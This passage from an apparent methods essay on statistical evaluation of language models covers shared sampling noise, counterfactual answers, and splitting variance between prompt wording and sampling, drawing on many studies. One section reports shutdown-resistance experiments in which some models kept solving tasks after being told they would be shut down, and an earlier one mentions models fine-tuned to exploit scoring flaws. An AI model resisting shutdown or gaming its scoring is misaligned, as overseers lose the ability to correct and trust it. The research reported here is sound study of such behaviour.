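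*Waste Not, Want Not* (De Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore, 2025) deals with this by recycling the noise. Both answers start with one noise value per token in the vocabulary and carry these values from one position to the next. After each step, the sampler gives the chosen token a new value from a list that both answers share. It also rescales the other tokens' values, because a token that wasn't chosen is likely to have had low noise, and reusing that value unchanged would distort the token's probability at the next step.

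The test used 300 questions and a paraphrase of each, and a separate model scored how similar the two answers were in meaning. For the base version of Llama 3, the average score was 71.2 with independent noise, 76.7 with noise shared position by position, and 80.1 with recycled noise. The gains were smaller for chat models, whose answers were already more alike. The probabilities for each prompt were the same throughout, so the higher scores don't reflect a more consistent policy.

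### Where sharing noise fails

To reuse the same random draws, the evaluator has to control the sampler or have the token probabilities and sample separately. Outside researchers can do neither with many commercial models, although the companies could use shared noise in their own tests. Setting a seed is enough when both answers are generated from the beginning, but not when a researcher edits an answer partway through and generates the rest again. As Chatzi and colleagues point out, the random number generator would then restart its sequence at the wrong token.

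The models also need the same vocabulary, because each noise value belongs to a particular token. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting models with different vocabularies to produce one character at a time, but the conversion relies on approximations that might change which model performs better.

Reusing the same noise across questions can create a false tendency. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) describes runs in which Qwen2.5-7B answered every multiple-choice question with the same seed. If a run's noise made the letter B more likely, for example, it would do so on every question. The shares of A, B, C and D varied between runs 11.8 times as much as they would have if the questions' answers had been unrelated. With independent draws, the ratio was 1.03. A researcher who saw only one same-seed run could mistake its noise for the model's preference.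 To avoid this, an evaluation can use the same noise for all models on a given question but draw new noise for each question.

### "What would it have said?"

Suppose the model with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 has just answered no to the original wording. The probabilities do not determine whether it would have answered yes to the new one, because different samplers can produce the same probabilities and give different answers. For example, a sampler could use one random number u for both wordings, answering yes to the original wording when u is below 0.6 and to the new wording when u is above 0.3.

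| Noise for the two wordings | How often the answers disagree | Chance of yes to the new wording, after no to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Shared Gumbel noise | 10% | 25% |
| Independent | 46% | 70% |
| One number, read in opposite directions | 70% | 100% |

All three samplers answer yes 60 percent of the time to the original wording and 70 percent to the new one, so no number of ordinary samples can show which sampler is right. This problem is called non-identifiability. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that it arises even with the ordinary method of adding up probabilities until the total passes a random number. With four possible outcomes, listing them in a different order changes which outcome would have occurred.

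Oberst and Sontag reply that some samplers give more sensible answers than others. They propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which a prompt change may switch a model's answer from i to j only if the change multiplies j's probability by more than i's. In the example, the new wording raises the probability of yes and lowers that of no, so a model that said yes to the original wording must say yes to the new one. The sampler that reads its number in opposite directions violates this condition, because half of its yeses turn into noes. Gumbel-max always satisfies it, because the noise stays fixed and another token can replace the chosen one only if its logit rises relative to the chosen token's.

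With two answers, stability fully determines what the model would have said. With three or more it does not, and *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) shows that other stable methods exist besides Gumbel-max. Haugh and Singal also argue that stability can permit results it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a treatment changes the chances of a bad, better or best outcome from 20, 30 and 50 percent to 20, 20 and 60 percent. Stability allows a patient who had the "better" outcome without treatment to have a bad one with it, even if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Haugh and Singal prefer to calculate the range of answers across all possible mechanisms. For the model that said no, that range is 25 to 100 percent.

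Beckers rejects the need for shared noise in such questions. If the draw is truly random, the answer the model would have given to another prompt is just a new draw for that prompt, so the chance of yes is 70 percent whatever the model said before. On this view, stability is an added preference for answers close to the original. That preference suits a teacher who wants a student's essay changed as little as possible, but small prompt changes that would have produced a very different answer become harder to find for someone looking for them.

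None of this affects the use of shared noise to compare average scores. Any sampler with the right probabilities gives the same average difference, so the evaluator can choose the one with the least variance, and Lorberbom and colleagues train the sampler for this purpose. But a claim that a particular "no" would have been a "yes" depends on the sampler as well as the model, so a researcher who makes it should specify the sampler or give the whole range of results across samplers.

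## How much of the variation comes from the wording of the prompt?

To find out how much a model's answers depend on the wording, a researcher can write M wordings of the same question and draw K answers to each. This makes it possible to split the variance of the answers into a part that comes from the draws and a part that comes from the wordings. (Whether the second part counts as noise is a separate question.)

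### Splitting the variance

Score each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and write p for the probability of yes on a given wording. If the researcher picks a wording at random and draws one answer, the law of total variance gives

Var(answer) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term is the average within-prompt variance, and the second is the between-prompt variance. Miller's formula for test scores has the same form, with questions in place of wordings. The imaginary models A, B and C all answer yes 70 percent of the time overall, so each has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, but the split differs:

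| Model | Probability of yes | Within-prompt variance | Between-prompt variance | Share due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on every wording | 0.21 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 on 70% of wordings, 0 on 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 100% |
| C | 0.9 on half, 0.5 on half | 0.17 | 0.04 | 19% |

For model C, the within-prompt variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on half of the wordings and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the rest, which averages 0.17. The probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 are both 0.2 away from the overall 0.7, so the between-prompt variance is 0.2² = 0.04.

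Disagreement rates give the same split. The probability that two answers disagree is twice the within-prompt variance if they respond to the same wording, and twice the total variance if they respond to different, randomly chosen wordings. For model C, these probabilities are 34 and 42 percent, so the share of variance due to wording is again 1 − 34/42, or 19 percent.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measured how often two answers to a question disagree, meaning one is right and the other wrong, when the wording is the same and when it differs. They gave four models 402 questions from three benchmarks, with seven wordings of each question, and drew five answers to each wording at a temperature of 0.7. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers disagreed 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same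 and 17.2 percent of the time when it differed. Wording therefore accounts for 1 − 6.6/17.2, or 62 percent, of the variance in whether this model gets a given question right. Answers to different wordings disagreed significantly more often in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Llama-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1 percent of questions right, so there was little variance to split.

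The split matters when a model gets several attempts at a question. Suppose yes is the right answer and model B gets five attempts. If all five use the same randomly chosen wording, there is a 70 percent chance that all are correct and a 30 percent chance that all are wrong. If each attempt uses a new wording, the chance that all five are correct falls to 17 percent, but the chance that at least one is correct rises to 99.8 percent. Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, with smaller differences. Spreading five attempts over five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points.

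Two models with the same average score can suit different uses. In the main experiment, which used greedy decoding, Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B averaged within 0.1 points of each other on MMLU across many wordings. Llama-3 8B was 10.0 points more likely to get a question right with every one of five wordings, but 9.3 points less likely to get it right with at least one.

### Sampling noise in the averages

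The easiest way to look for an effect of wording is to compare the average answer to each wording, but these averages also contain sampling noise. With K draws per wording, their expected variance is

Var(observed averages) = between + within / K

where "between" and "within" are the between-prompt variance and the average within-prompt variance. With ten draws per wording, model A's averages have a variance of 0.021, or a standard deviation of 14 percentage points. It would be unremarkable to see five yeses on one wording and nine on another, although the wording has no effect.

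The correction, which Wang applies to test questions, is to subtract within / K from the variance of the averages. For yes-or-no answers, the estimate of the within-prompt variance for one wording is p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1), where p̂ is the observed share of yeses. With ten draws per wording, model C's averages have an expected variance of 0.057, and subtracting 0.017 leaves the correct 0.04.

In *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026), ten models described alien creatures, and a panel of three language models scored each description from 0 to 10 by how many features differed from those of Earth animals. To test the effect of wording, the researchers wrote five new versions of the prompt and collected ten descriptions per model for each. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 6.57, 3.80, 4.50, 3.97 and 3.93 on the five versions.

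The variance of these averages is 1.34. On the original prompt, the model's scores had a standard deviation of 1.50. If its scores vary about as much on the new versions, sampling noise accounts for 1.50² / 10 = 0.23 of the 1.34. The remaining between-prompt variance is about 1.12, a third of the total variance of a single score.

Nearly all of this third comes from one of the five versions, which asks for an "organism" on "a planet other than Earth" instead of a creature on an alien planet. All ten models scored higher on it than on the original prompt. The averages for the other four versions have a variance of 0.10, less than the 0.23 expected from sampling noise alone, so the estimated between-prompt variance without it is negative. Negative estimates can occur by chance when wording has little or no effect, and researchers usually report them as zero.

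The size of the correction also varies by model. Sampling noise makes up about 7 percent of the variance among the averages for GPT-6 Astra and 45 percent for Ministral 3 14B, whose descriptions vary more from draw to draw. Only one of the 15 pairs of wordings ranked the models similarly enough to meet Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen's standard, a rank correlation of at least 0.9. They acknowledge that sampling noise may partly explain the low agreement.

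Estimating sampling noise requires at least two answers to the same wording. With only one answer per wording, we cannot separate that noise from the effect of the wording, so we cannot distinguish models A, B and C.

Much research on prompts samples only one reply per prompt, according to Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle and drew 100 replies to each of ten prompts. GPT 5.1 averaged 216 ideas for the basic prompt and 149 when the prompt contained spelling errors, with standard deviations of 132 and 92. If the counts were normally distributed, a comparison of one reply to each prompt would show more ideas for the misspelled prompt about a third of the time. With 100 replies to each prompt, the difference of 67 ideas is about four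 standard errors.

### How to allocate the draws

A researcher who wants the model's average answer across all wordings has to decide how many wordings to use and how many answers to draw from each. The variance of the estimated average is

Var(overall average) = between / M + within / (MK)

The table gives the standard errors for four ways of using 100 draws.

| Design | Model A | Model B | Model C |
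|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 draws | 0.046 | 0.458 | 0.204 |
| 10 wordings, 10 draws each | 0.046 | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| 50 wordings, 2 draws each | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.050 |
| 100 wordings, 1 draw each | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.046 |

With a single wording, model C's standard error can't fall below 0.20, however many answers the researcher draws. Using 100 wordings once each gives the most precise average, but the researcher can't then separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling. Using 50 wordings twice each makes this possible and raises model C's standard error only from 0.046 to 0.050.

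In practice, someone has to write each wording and check that it means the same as the others. If adding a wording takes as much effort as c draws, the design that reaches a given precision with the least effort uses K = √(c × within / between) draws per wording. For model C, with c = 20, K is √(20 × 0.17 / 0.04), or about nine.

Benchmarks add a complication, because the same instructions usually accompany every question. A change to these instructions can make the model better or worse on the whole test, and it can also help on some questions and hurt on others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the two effects separately. For N questions, M versions of the instructions and K draws, a simplified form of the variance is

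Var(score) = V_question / N + V_wording / M + V_both / (NM) + V_draw / (NMK)

V_wording is the variance of the instructions' effect on the whole test, and V_both is the variance of their effects on particular questions. Adding questions shrinks every term except V_wording / M. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on 10,000 questions, which gives a usual standard error of 0.4 points, and changing the instructions typically moves the score by 1 point. With one version of the instructions, the true standard error is then about 1.1 points, and the usual 95 percent interval would contain the model's average score across versions only about half the time.

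Messing tested several ways of using a fixed number of calls on MMLU. A plan based on the full formula added questions until none were left, then added wordings. Asking each question three times in one wording gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times the plan's. Asking each question once in one wording stopped improving when the questions ran out, and with larger budgets its error was about twice the plan's.

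Repeated draws also added little precision for the computation they required on AILuminate, a safety benchmark on which language models grade the answers. Using three graders and three versions of the grading instructions, instead of one of each, reduced the projected standard error by 49 percent and required nine times as many grading calls. Increasing to five versions, with eight draws for each combination of grader and version, reduced it by only another 5 percent and required 120 times as many calls as the original setup.

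### Splitting the entropy of answer classes

Variance suits scores and yes-or-no answers. When answers fall into several classes with no natural order, the researcher can split the entropy instead:

H(G) = I(G;V) + H(G|V)

G is the answer class and V is the wording. H(G) is the entropy of all the answers pooled together, and H(G|V) is the entropy of the answers to each wording, averaged over wordings. The difference between them, I(G;V), is the mutual information between wording and answer. It is zero if every wording gives the same distribution of answers.

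H(G) is 0.61 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms) for models A, B and C. The mutual information is 0 for model A and 0.61 for model B. For model C, the entropy is 0.33 on half of the wordings and 0.69 on the other half. The average is 0.51, so the mutual information is 0.61 − 0.51 = 0.10. Wording therefore accounts for 17 percent of model C's entropy, close to its 19 percent share of the variance.

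Small samples tend to exaggerate mutual information. They underestimate entropy, which is the bias McCabe and colleagues correct for, and the bias is larger for H(G|V) than for H(G) because each wording has only K answers while the pool has MK. Mutual information is H(G) minus H(G|V), so the estimate tends to be too large. With one draw per wording, the estimated H(G|V) is always zero, so all the entropy seems to come from the wording. *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) describes the same error in research on the brain, where chance differences in a neuron's responses to different stimuli make the neuron seem more informative than it is.

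For larger samples, the bias is approximately

(M − 1)(R − 1) / (2MK)

where R is the number of answer classes. With three wordings, 20 draws each and two classes, it is 0.017 nats. Researchers can subtract an estimate of the bias, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) does with a method called the Panzeri–Treves correction.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) used the entropy split to test whether irrelevant cues change a model's answers. They asked 20 short, mostly factual questions in three framings, one neutral and two with an added cue. For example, when asking whether driving barefoot is illegal in the United States, the user offered a tip in one framing and made a threat in another. For each question, the researchers drew 20 answers to each framing, shuffled all 60 together, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them into groups of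 mutually compatible answers. The judge model saw only the neutral version of the question.

The 16 commercial chat models hardly varied. Each took a single position in all 60 answers on at least 17 of the 20 questions, and each model's average H(G) was below 0.08 nats, less than the 0.085 nats produced by one differing answer among 60. The test also included versions of GPT-4.1 that had received further training on a narrow task. The version trained to write insecure code averaged 0.54 nats, and the one trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored averaged 0.64. Both took more than one position on every question.

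Where there was much variation, H(G|V) was several times as large as I(G;V), so most of the variation came from repeated draws on the same framing. The small-sample bias can't explain this, because it makes the framing look more important than it is. However, the 20 questions and their cues were a small selection, and Graham and colleagues treat the test as a check on their main study rather than a result in its own right.

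### Why the published percentages disagree

Estimates of how much variance comes from the prompt range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different prompts, outcomes and temperatures, and calculated the prompt's share of different totals.

The outcome alone can make a large difference. Haase and colleagues measured two things in the same replies, the originality of the ideas on a scale from 1 to 5 and the number of ideas:

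| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular combinations of model and prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated draws | 11% | 34% |

Several of the prompts encouraged original ideas, but none asked for more ideas, which helps explain why the prompt mattered so much less for the second outcome.

These percentages are shares of a total that includes differences between the 12 models. For a single model, the between-prompt variance is the sum of the first and third rows, and the within-prompt variance is the last row. On average, the prompt then accounts for 82 percent of a model's variance in originality and about 31 percent of its variance in the number of ideas. These figures can be compared with the 19 percent for model C.

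The choice of prompts matters too. Only four of the ten prompts were minor variations on the basic one, such as a rephrasing or added spelling errors. Others gave the model new advice, and one told it that it was the most creative person on the planet. For Grok 4.1, the published averages and standard deviations imply that the prompt accounts for 92 percent of the variance in originality across all ten prompts, but 42 percent across the basic prompt and its four minor variations. Both figures are correct, but the 92 percent figure mostly measures how well the model responds to creative instructions.

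*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered benchmark questions more harshly. By default, its typo program had a 50 percent chance of changing each word. Other changes added stray quotation marks, line breaks or spaces, gave the model a persona, or paraphrased the question. A language model checked 2,400 questions with typos or with deleted, split or merged words, and flagged only five as missing information needed for the answer. The changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the six open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The rest came from differences in question difficulty.

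Romanou and colleagues ran each version of a question only once. Their appendix gives a formula with terms for the question, the prompt and the run, but a single run cannot separate the last two, so they describe the prompt's share as an upper bound. If a model had a 70 percent chance of answering every question correctly in every wording, like model A, this method would attribute nearly all the variance to the prompt. The problem is probably smaller for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran at temperature zero, because that setting removes most of the sampling noise.

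Ordinary paraphrases had little effect on most models' accuracy in this study. For each model, Romanou and colleagues recorded the largest loss of accuracy from each kind of change, averaged over six benchmarks. Typos and other changes to words lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Paraphrases lowered GPT-5's accuracy by 5.7 points, but no other model's by more than 1.2. The overall figure of one half is therefore a poor guide to how a model copes with careful users who phrase things differently. A single type of change also altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases.

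In *Brittlebench*, Romanou and colleagues attribute more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt, while Messing attributes only 2.7 percent to it. Messing compared four plain versions of the prompt, and average accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across them. The two percentages are also shares of different totals. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of single answers, so every question that changes from right to wrong adds to the prompt's share. Messing split the variance of the average score, where changes in opposite directions on different questions mostly cancel out.

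Measuring against a different total variance can also raise wording's share. Wording accounts for 19 percent of the variance of a single answer from model C, but 70 percent of the variance of the overall average (0.004 of 0.0057) in the design with ten wordings and ten draws each. More draws per wording would raise this share further without any change in the model.

The wording of a prompt can have little effect on average but still affect models differently. On AILuminate, Messing attributes less than 0.5 percent of the variation in ratings to the average effect of how the grading instructions were worded. Another 12.4 percent came from wordings that affected the three graders differently. A researcher who uses only one grader would have to account for both effects.

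Temperature changes the share of variance that comes from wording, even if nothing else differs. Suppose a model always answers in a single token, and says yes with probability 0.55 on half of the wordings and 0.45 on the rest. At temperature 1, the between-prompt variance is 0.0025 out of a total of 0.25, so wording accounts for 1 percent. With greedy decoding, the model always answers yes on the first half and no on the second, so wording accounts for 100 percent. Miller gives examples of the same effect with questions instead of wordings.

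Wording can therefore account for a very high share of the variation when there is little sampling noise. Faghih and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with greedy decoding. Repeated runs of one wording differed in correctness in 0.2 to 4.9 percent of cases, compared with up to 16.4 percent for different wordings. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and rate its progress on a task. The ratings had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across ten repeated calls with the same instruction and 0.52 across paraphrases of it. Squaring these figures suggests that wording caused roughly 97 percent of the variance.

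Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, combined wording and sampling into one measure and compared it with the differences between models. They asked 12 models ten questions from an international survey of values. To measure sampling noise, they asked each question ten times with one prompt and different seeds. To measure the effect of wording, they asked it once with each of 30 prompts, which varied in tone and in how they described the person answering. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

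ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The first two terms are the standard deviations of the answers in these two tests, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, or 42 percent. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that in these cases the noise is too large for a single survey to show how a model's values differ from other models' values.

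The ratio tends to overstate the noise because its numerator adds standard deviations, whereas independent errors combine by adding their variances. If both terms are 0.6, their sum is 1.2, while the square root of the summed variances is 0.85. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as a cautious upper limit. The ratio can also include the same noise twice, because each of the 30 prompts received only one answer, so σ_prompt includes sampling noise too. For a model sampled at its usual temperature, σ_prompt would be about as large as σ_seed even if the wording had no effect.

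The open models ran at temperature 1 when sampling noise was tested and at temperature 0 when wording was tested, so the two standard deviations describe different policies. The commercial models ran at their default settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation between repeated runs on any question, and Nguyen and Ahmad treat this as an underestimate. The ratio's denominator depends on which models were included, so adding one with unusual answers could lower the ratio for all the others.

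One of their results avoids most of these problems. They placed ten of the 12 models on a map that political scientists use to compare countries' values, and averaged each model's position over ten prompts in each tone. The other two models refused to answer some of the questions, so they couldn't be placed. Switching from a neutral to a friendly or combative tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1. Both models ran at temperature zero in this test, so sampling noise can't explain the shift or the difference between the models.

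## Is variation across wordings noise or part of the policy?

The imaginary model B always answers yes to seven of ten wordings of a question and no to the other three. Its no answers are repeatable, so they belong to the policy. But if nothing in the meaning of those three wordings would lead anyone to expect a no, a researcher who happens to pick one of them will be misled by chance into concluding that the model favours no, just like someone who happened to sample an untypical answer. The variation across wordings then acts as noise for this researcher, even though it is a fixed feature of the policy.

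### The case for each classification

A policy gives the probability of each output for each exact prompt, so if two wordings produce different output probabilities, that difference is part of the policy by definition. There are also practical reasons to treat it that way. If a company puts every customer complaint into one fixed template, the template's wording affects every response, and drawing more samples will not average out that effect. If a particular wording reliably gets dangerous instructions out of a model, attackers can use it whether or not anyone can explain why it works.

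The case for calling variation across wordings noise is that most claims about models concern meaning, and a rational system should give the same response to two prompts with the same meaning. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) traces this expectation to formal semantics, where the meaning of a sentence depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. On this view, any difference in the responses carries no information about the subject of the question. The difference can be repeatable and still be noise, since the pseudorandom numbers behind each draw are repeatable too.

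Subasic and colleagues also explain that the expectation may fail because readers draw conclusions from a writer's choice of words. If a prompt asks whether a reply is "clear and easy to comprehend" rather than "understandable", the longer phrase suggests that clarity is in doubt, and a grader may apply a higher standard.

Researchers can resolve much of the dispute by stating the scope of their claim. If they claim that the model answers no to one exact prompt, other wordings are irrelevant. If they claim that it answers yes 70 percent of the time across the ways customers ask the question, wording effects are a source of error in the estimate, and testing more wordings reduces that error. If they claim that it answers yes however people ask, model B's three wordings are counterexamples, and averaging would hide them.

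Even then, it may still be unclear why the answers changed. People may disagree about whether two prompts ask the same question, and an effect that looks arbitrary may have a cause that nobody has found.

### Rewordings that change the question

Sometimes the answers change because the new prompt asks for something different. A dispute about whether models resist being shut down shows how hard this can be to recognise. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, asked 13 leading models to solve a list of mathematics problems, running a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered later problems anyway. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted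 in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

Resistance rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. A version meant to make clear that the shutdown mattered more than the current task left Grok 4 at 67 percent. Telling it that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction" lowered the rate to 2 percent.

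Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argued that the models had received conflicting orders, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. They revised the prompt to state which order took priority and to explain that the models should comply by continuing to request problems. Resistance fell to zero in all three models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini, and stayed there when they added that a newer system would replace the model.

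BlueDot, which runs training in AI safety, published a small replication with o4-mini. Under the original instructions, which already asked the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished, it resisted in 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4 percent of 1,000 runs in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment. With instructions modelled on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, it resisted in none of 100. The drop is about four standard errors, too large for sampling noise to be a plausible explanation, although a true rate of up to 3.7 percent could still produce no cases. BlueDot changed several parts of the prompt at once, so the results can't show which sentence made the difference.

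Graham and colleagues interpret the original result as the model resolving an ambiguous prompt differently across samples. On this reading, the clarified prompt supplies information that the first one lacked, and the fall to zero is no more a sign of instability than an employee changing plans after learning which of two jobs is urgent. The 15 percent is still a real feature of the policy. It describes what o4-mini does when its instructions leave priorities unclear, but it provides little evidence of how the model would respond to other shutdown requests.

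A resistance rate of zero under a clear instruction does not show that a model lacks a strong tendency to finish its task, because an even stronger tendency to follow explicit instructions may be hiding it. A tendency to finish tasks would explain both teams' results without any drive to survive. It also fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's finding of full compliance when they moved the shutdown request to the end of the task. Ambiguity explains Grok 4's behaviour less well, since the model still resisted in about two thirds of runs after two attempts at clarification. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test that model. Thorstad points out that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and all of it from a single kind of task.

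### Cues with a systematic effect

Other changes, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, leave the question as it was but can still push the answers in a predictable direction. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in four orders that put heat at A, B, C and D in turn. The model answered A every time, so it was right only when heat came first.

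The model's probabilities are more informative than its answers. In the three orders where it was wrong, it still gave heat probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 among the options, and gave the option at A 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. Because a different option was at A each time, heat clearly has the highest average probability across all four orders. The preference for A is part of the policy, but because it is always for the same label, a researcher who wants to know what the model has learned about radiators can cancel it out. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes a method called PriDe that estimates a model's preference for each label by reordering the options on a few questions, then uses that estimate to correct the model's answers to the rest.

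When answer options are reordered, an unsure model can change its choice often without favouring any position. *Bits or permutations?* summarises work that separates the flip rate (the share of questions where the chosen option changes with the order) from the skew (how unevenly the model picks the different letters on those questions). Across 41 models and model versions, the flip rate was associated with accuracy and uncertainty, and the skew with the model's preference for particular labels.

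*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the answer options on questions from the American law school admission test changed 0.5 to 6.2 percent of the results for leading models such as GPT-5, and 25 to 30 percent for small models. Right answers became wrong about as often as wrong answers became right, and the paper concludes that the small models were responding at random. But a stable sensitivity to option order that helped on some questions and hurt on others would produce the same balance. Asking each question repeatedly with the options in the same order would distinguish the two explanations.

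A cue may shift a model's answers in the same direction under every wording but by very different amounts. In *AfriSyCo*, Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) tested seven open models on factual questions in six African languages. They took 1,415 cases in which a model had answered correctly and sent a follow-up message that named a wrong option, either as a possible answer or as the correct one. Calling the option correct rather than possible made the models choose it more often, by 42.5, 28.5 and 20.1 percentage points in the three sets of wordings. The models used greedy decoding, so sampling noise contributed little or nothing to these differences. The results support the claim that a confident assertion sways these models, but the average increase of 30.4 points is a poor guide to the increase under a fourth set of wordings.

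Even a request to check the answer was a cue. It lowered the share of wrong choices by 17.4 points on average and nearly doubled the effect of the assertion, from 20.5 points to 40.2.

### Effects peculiar to one string

Some wording effects have no known explanation. Subasic and colleagues studied language models that grade text, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's reply is interesting or whether an answer is correct. They had Claude 3 Opus paraphrase established grading prompts, four times each. Five models then graded the same material with every version of each prompt, at a temperature just above zero. People compared the prompts in pairs and rated how closely they asked for the same task, giving an average score of 76 out of 100.

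The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Five runs of the same prompt had a kappa of 0.89. Across different wordings, the paper's headline figure is 0.24, but its breakdown by task averages 0.40. Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

To look for a cause, the researchers used GPT-5 to code 50 prompts for six features:

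- the role they give the grader
- the form of the instruction
- the layout of the criteria
- the strictness of the output format
- the amount of context
- the style of the language

The researchers used kappa to measure how well different models agreed when given the same prompt. They then shuffled the feature labels 10,000 times among prompts for the same task to see what chance would produce. None of the six features reliably predicted agreement. Only a stricter output format seemed to help, with kappa rising by 0.076 for each step on a four-level scale. But the rise was 0.005 per step in a family of prompts that covered the whole scale, and the overall effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the other features.

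This is weaker evidence of arbitrariness than it may seem, because the test measured agreement between models, not the grades themselves. If the phrase "You are an expert evaluator" made every model a point stricter, the models would agree as much as before and the test would miss the effect. Also, with only about five prompts per task, chance alone accounts for a quarter to a half of the variation in agreement, so a moderate effect would be hard to detect.

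Averaging provides better evidence that the effects act as noise. On three sets of texts with public human ratings, the default prompt's grades correlated with the human ratings at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, while the average grade over all five wordings correlated at 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54. Averaging would probably not help so consistently if one wording were simply better than the rest, and the best single wording beat the default by at most 0.02. However, Subasic and colleagues did not compare this with averaging repeated grades from a single prompt, so they can't rule out that any extra grading would have helped.

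The low temperature makes the result harder to interpret. When the researchers repeated a fixed prompt at a temperature of 0.7, kappa was 0.39, about the same as the average across wordings at a temperature near zero. Near zero, variation that would otherwise appear between samples of the same prompt appears between prompts instead. Many of the disagreements may therefore involve grades that were almost equally likely, where any small change could have switched the result. Drawing several grades for each wording at a normal temperature would show how much the underlying probabilities had changed.

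### How to test a wording effect

The first step is to check whether the difference between wordings recurs in fresh samples. In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) asked GPT-4, a model now long out of date, how many times "mango" appeared in a list. One wording put the question before the list, and the other opened with "Here is a list" and put the question at the end. With 15 items and 500 trials per wording, the model was right 61.2 percent of the time with the first wording and 88.6 percent with the second. That difference is more than ten standard errors, clearly too large to be sampling noise. The second wording also did better at the other four list lengths.

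The replication doesn't show what caused the difference. The two prompts differ in the position of the list, the number of sentences and several small words, and any of these could be responsible. If a researcher suspects the position of the list, the second step is to write, for example, ten new wordings with the list first and ten with the list last, varying everything else within each group, and compare the two groups.

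If the list-first wordings do better by a similar amount, the researcher has found a cue and can include it in the claim. If the two groups perform equally well while the original pair still differs, the effect is specific to those two strings, and the researcher should treat it as error in a claim about GPT-4's ability to count. The precision of this test depends mainly on the number of wordings. If accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points among wordings of the same type, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 4.5 points, even with unlimited draws from each wording. That is small enough to make an effect of 27 points obvious, but not one of 5 points.

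A well-known result lost much of its support when researchers repeated the experiment and varied the prompt format. GSM-Symbolic (2025) changed the names and numbers in 100 school mathematics problems, found that 25 models did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models do not really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models using a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between problems. Only eight showed a significant change. They then tested those eight with four new prompt formats, and for five of the models the effect was no longer significant in any format.

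An effect that loses statistical significance may still exist, especially with only 100 original problems. But a general failure to reason should not depend on how the instructions are formatted. Długosz and colleagues also found that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which can make the arithmetic harder, so GSM-Symbolic had partly changed the question being asked.

### Wordings as a sample

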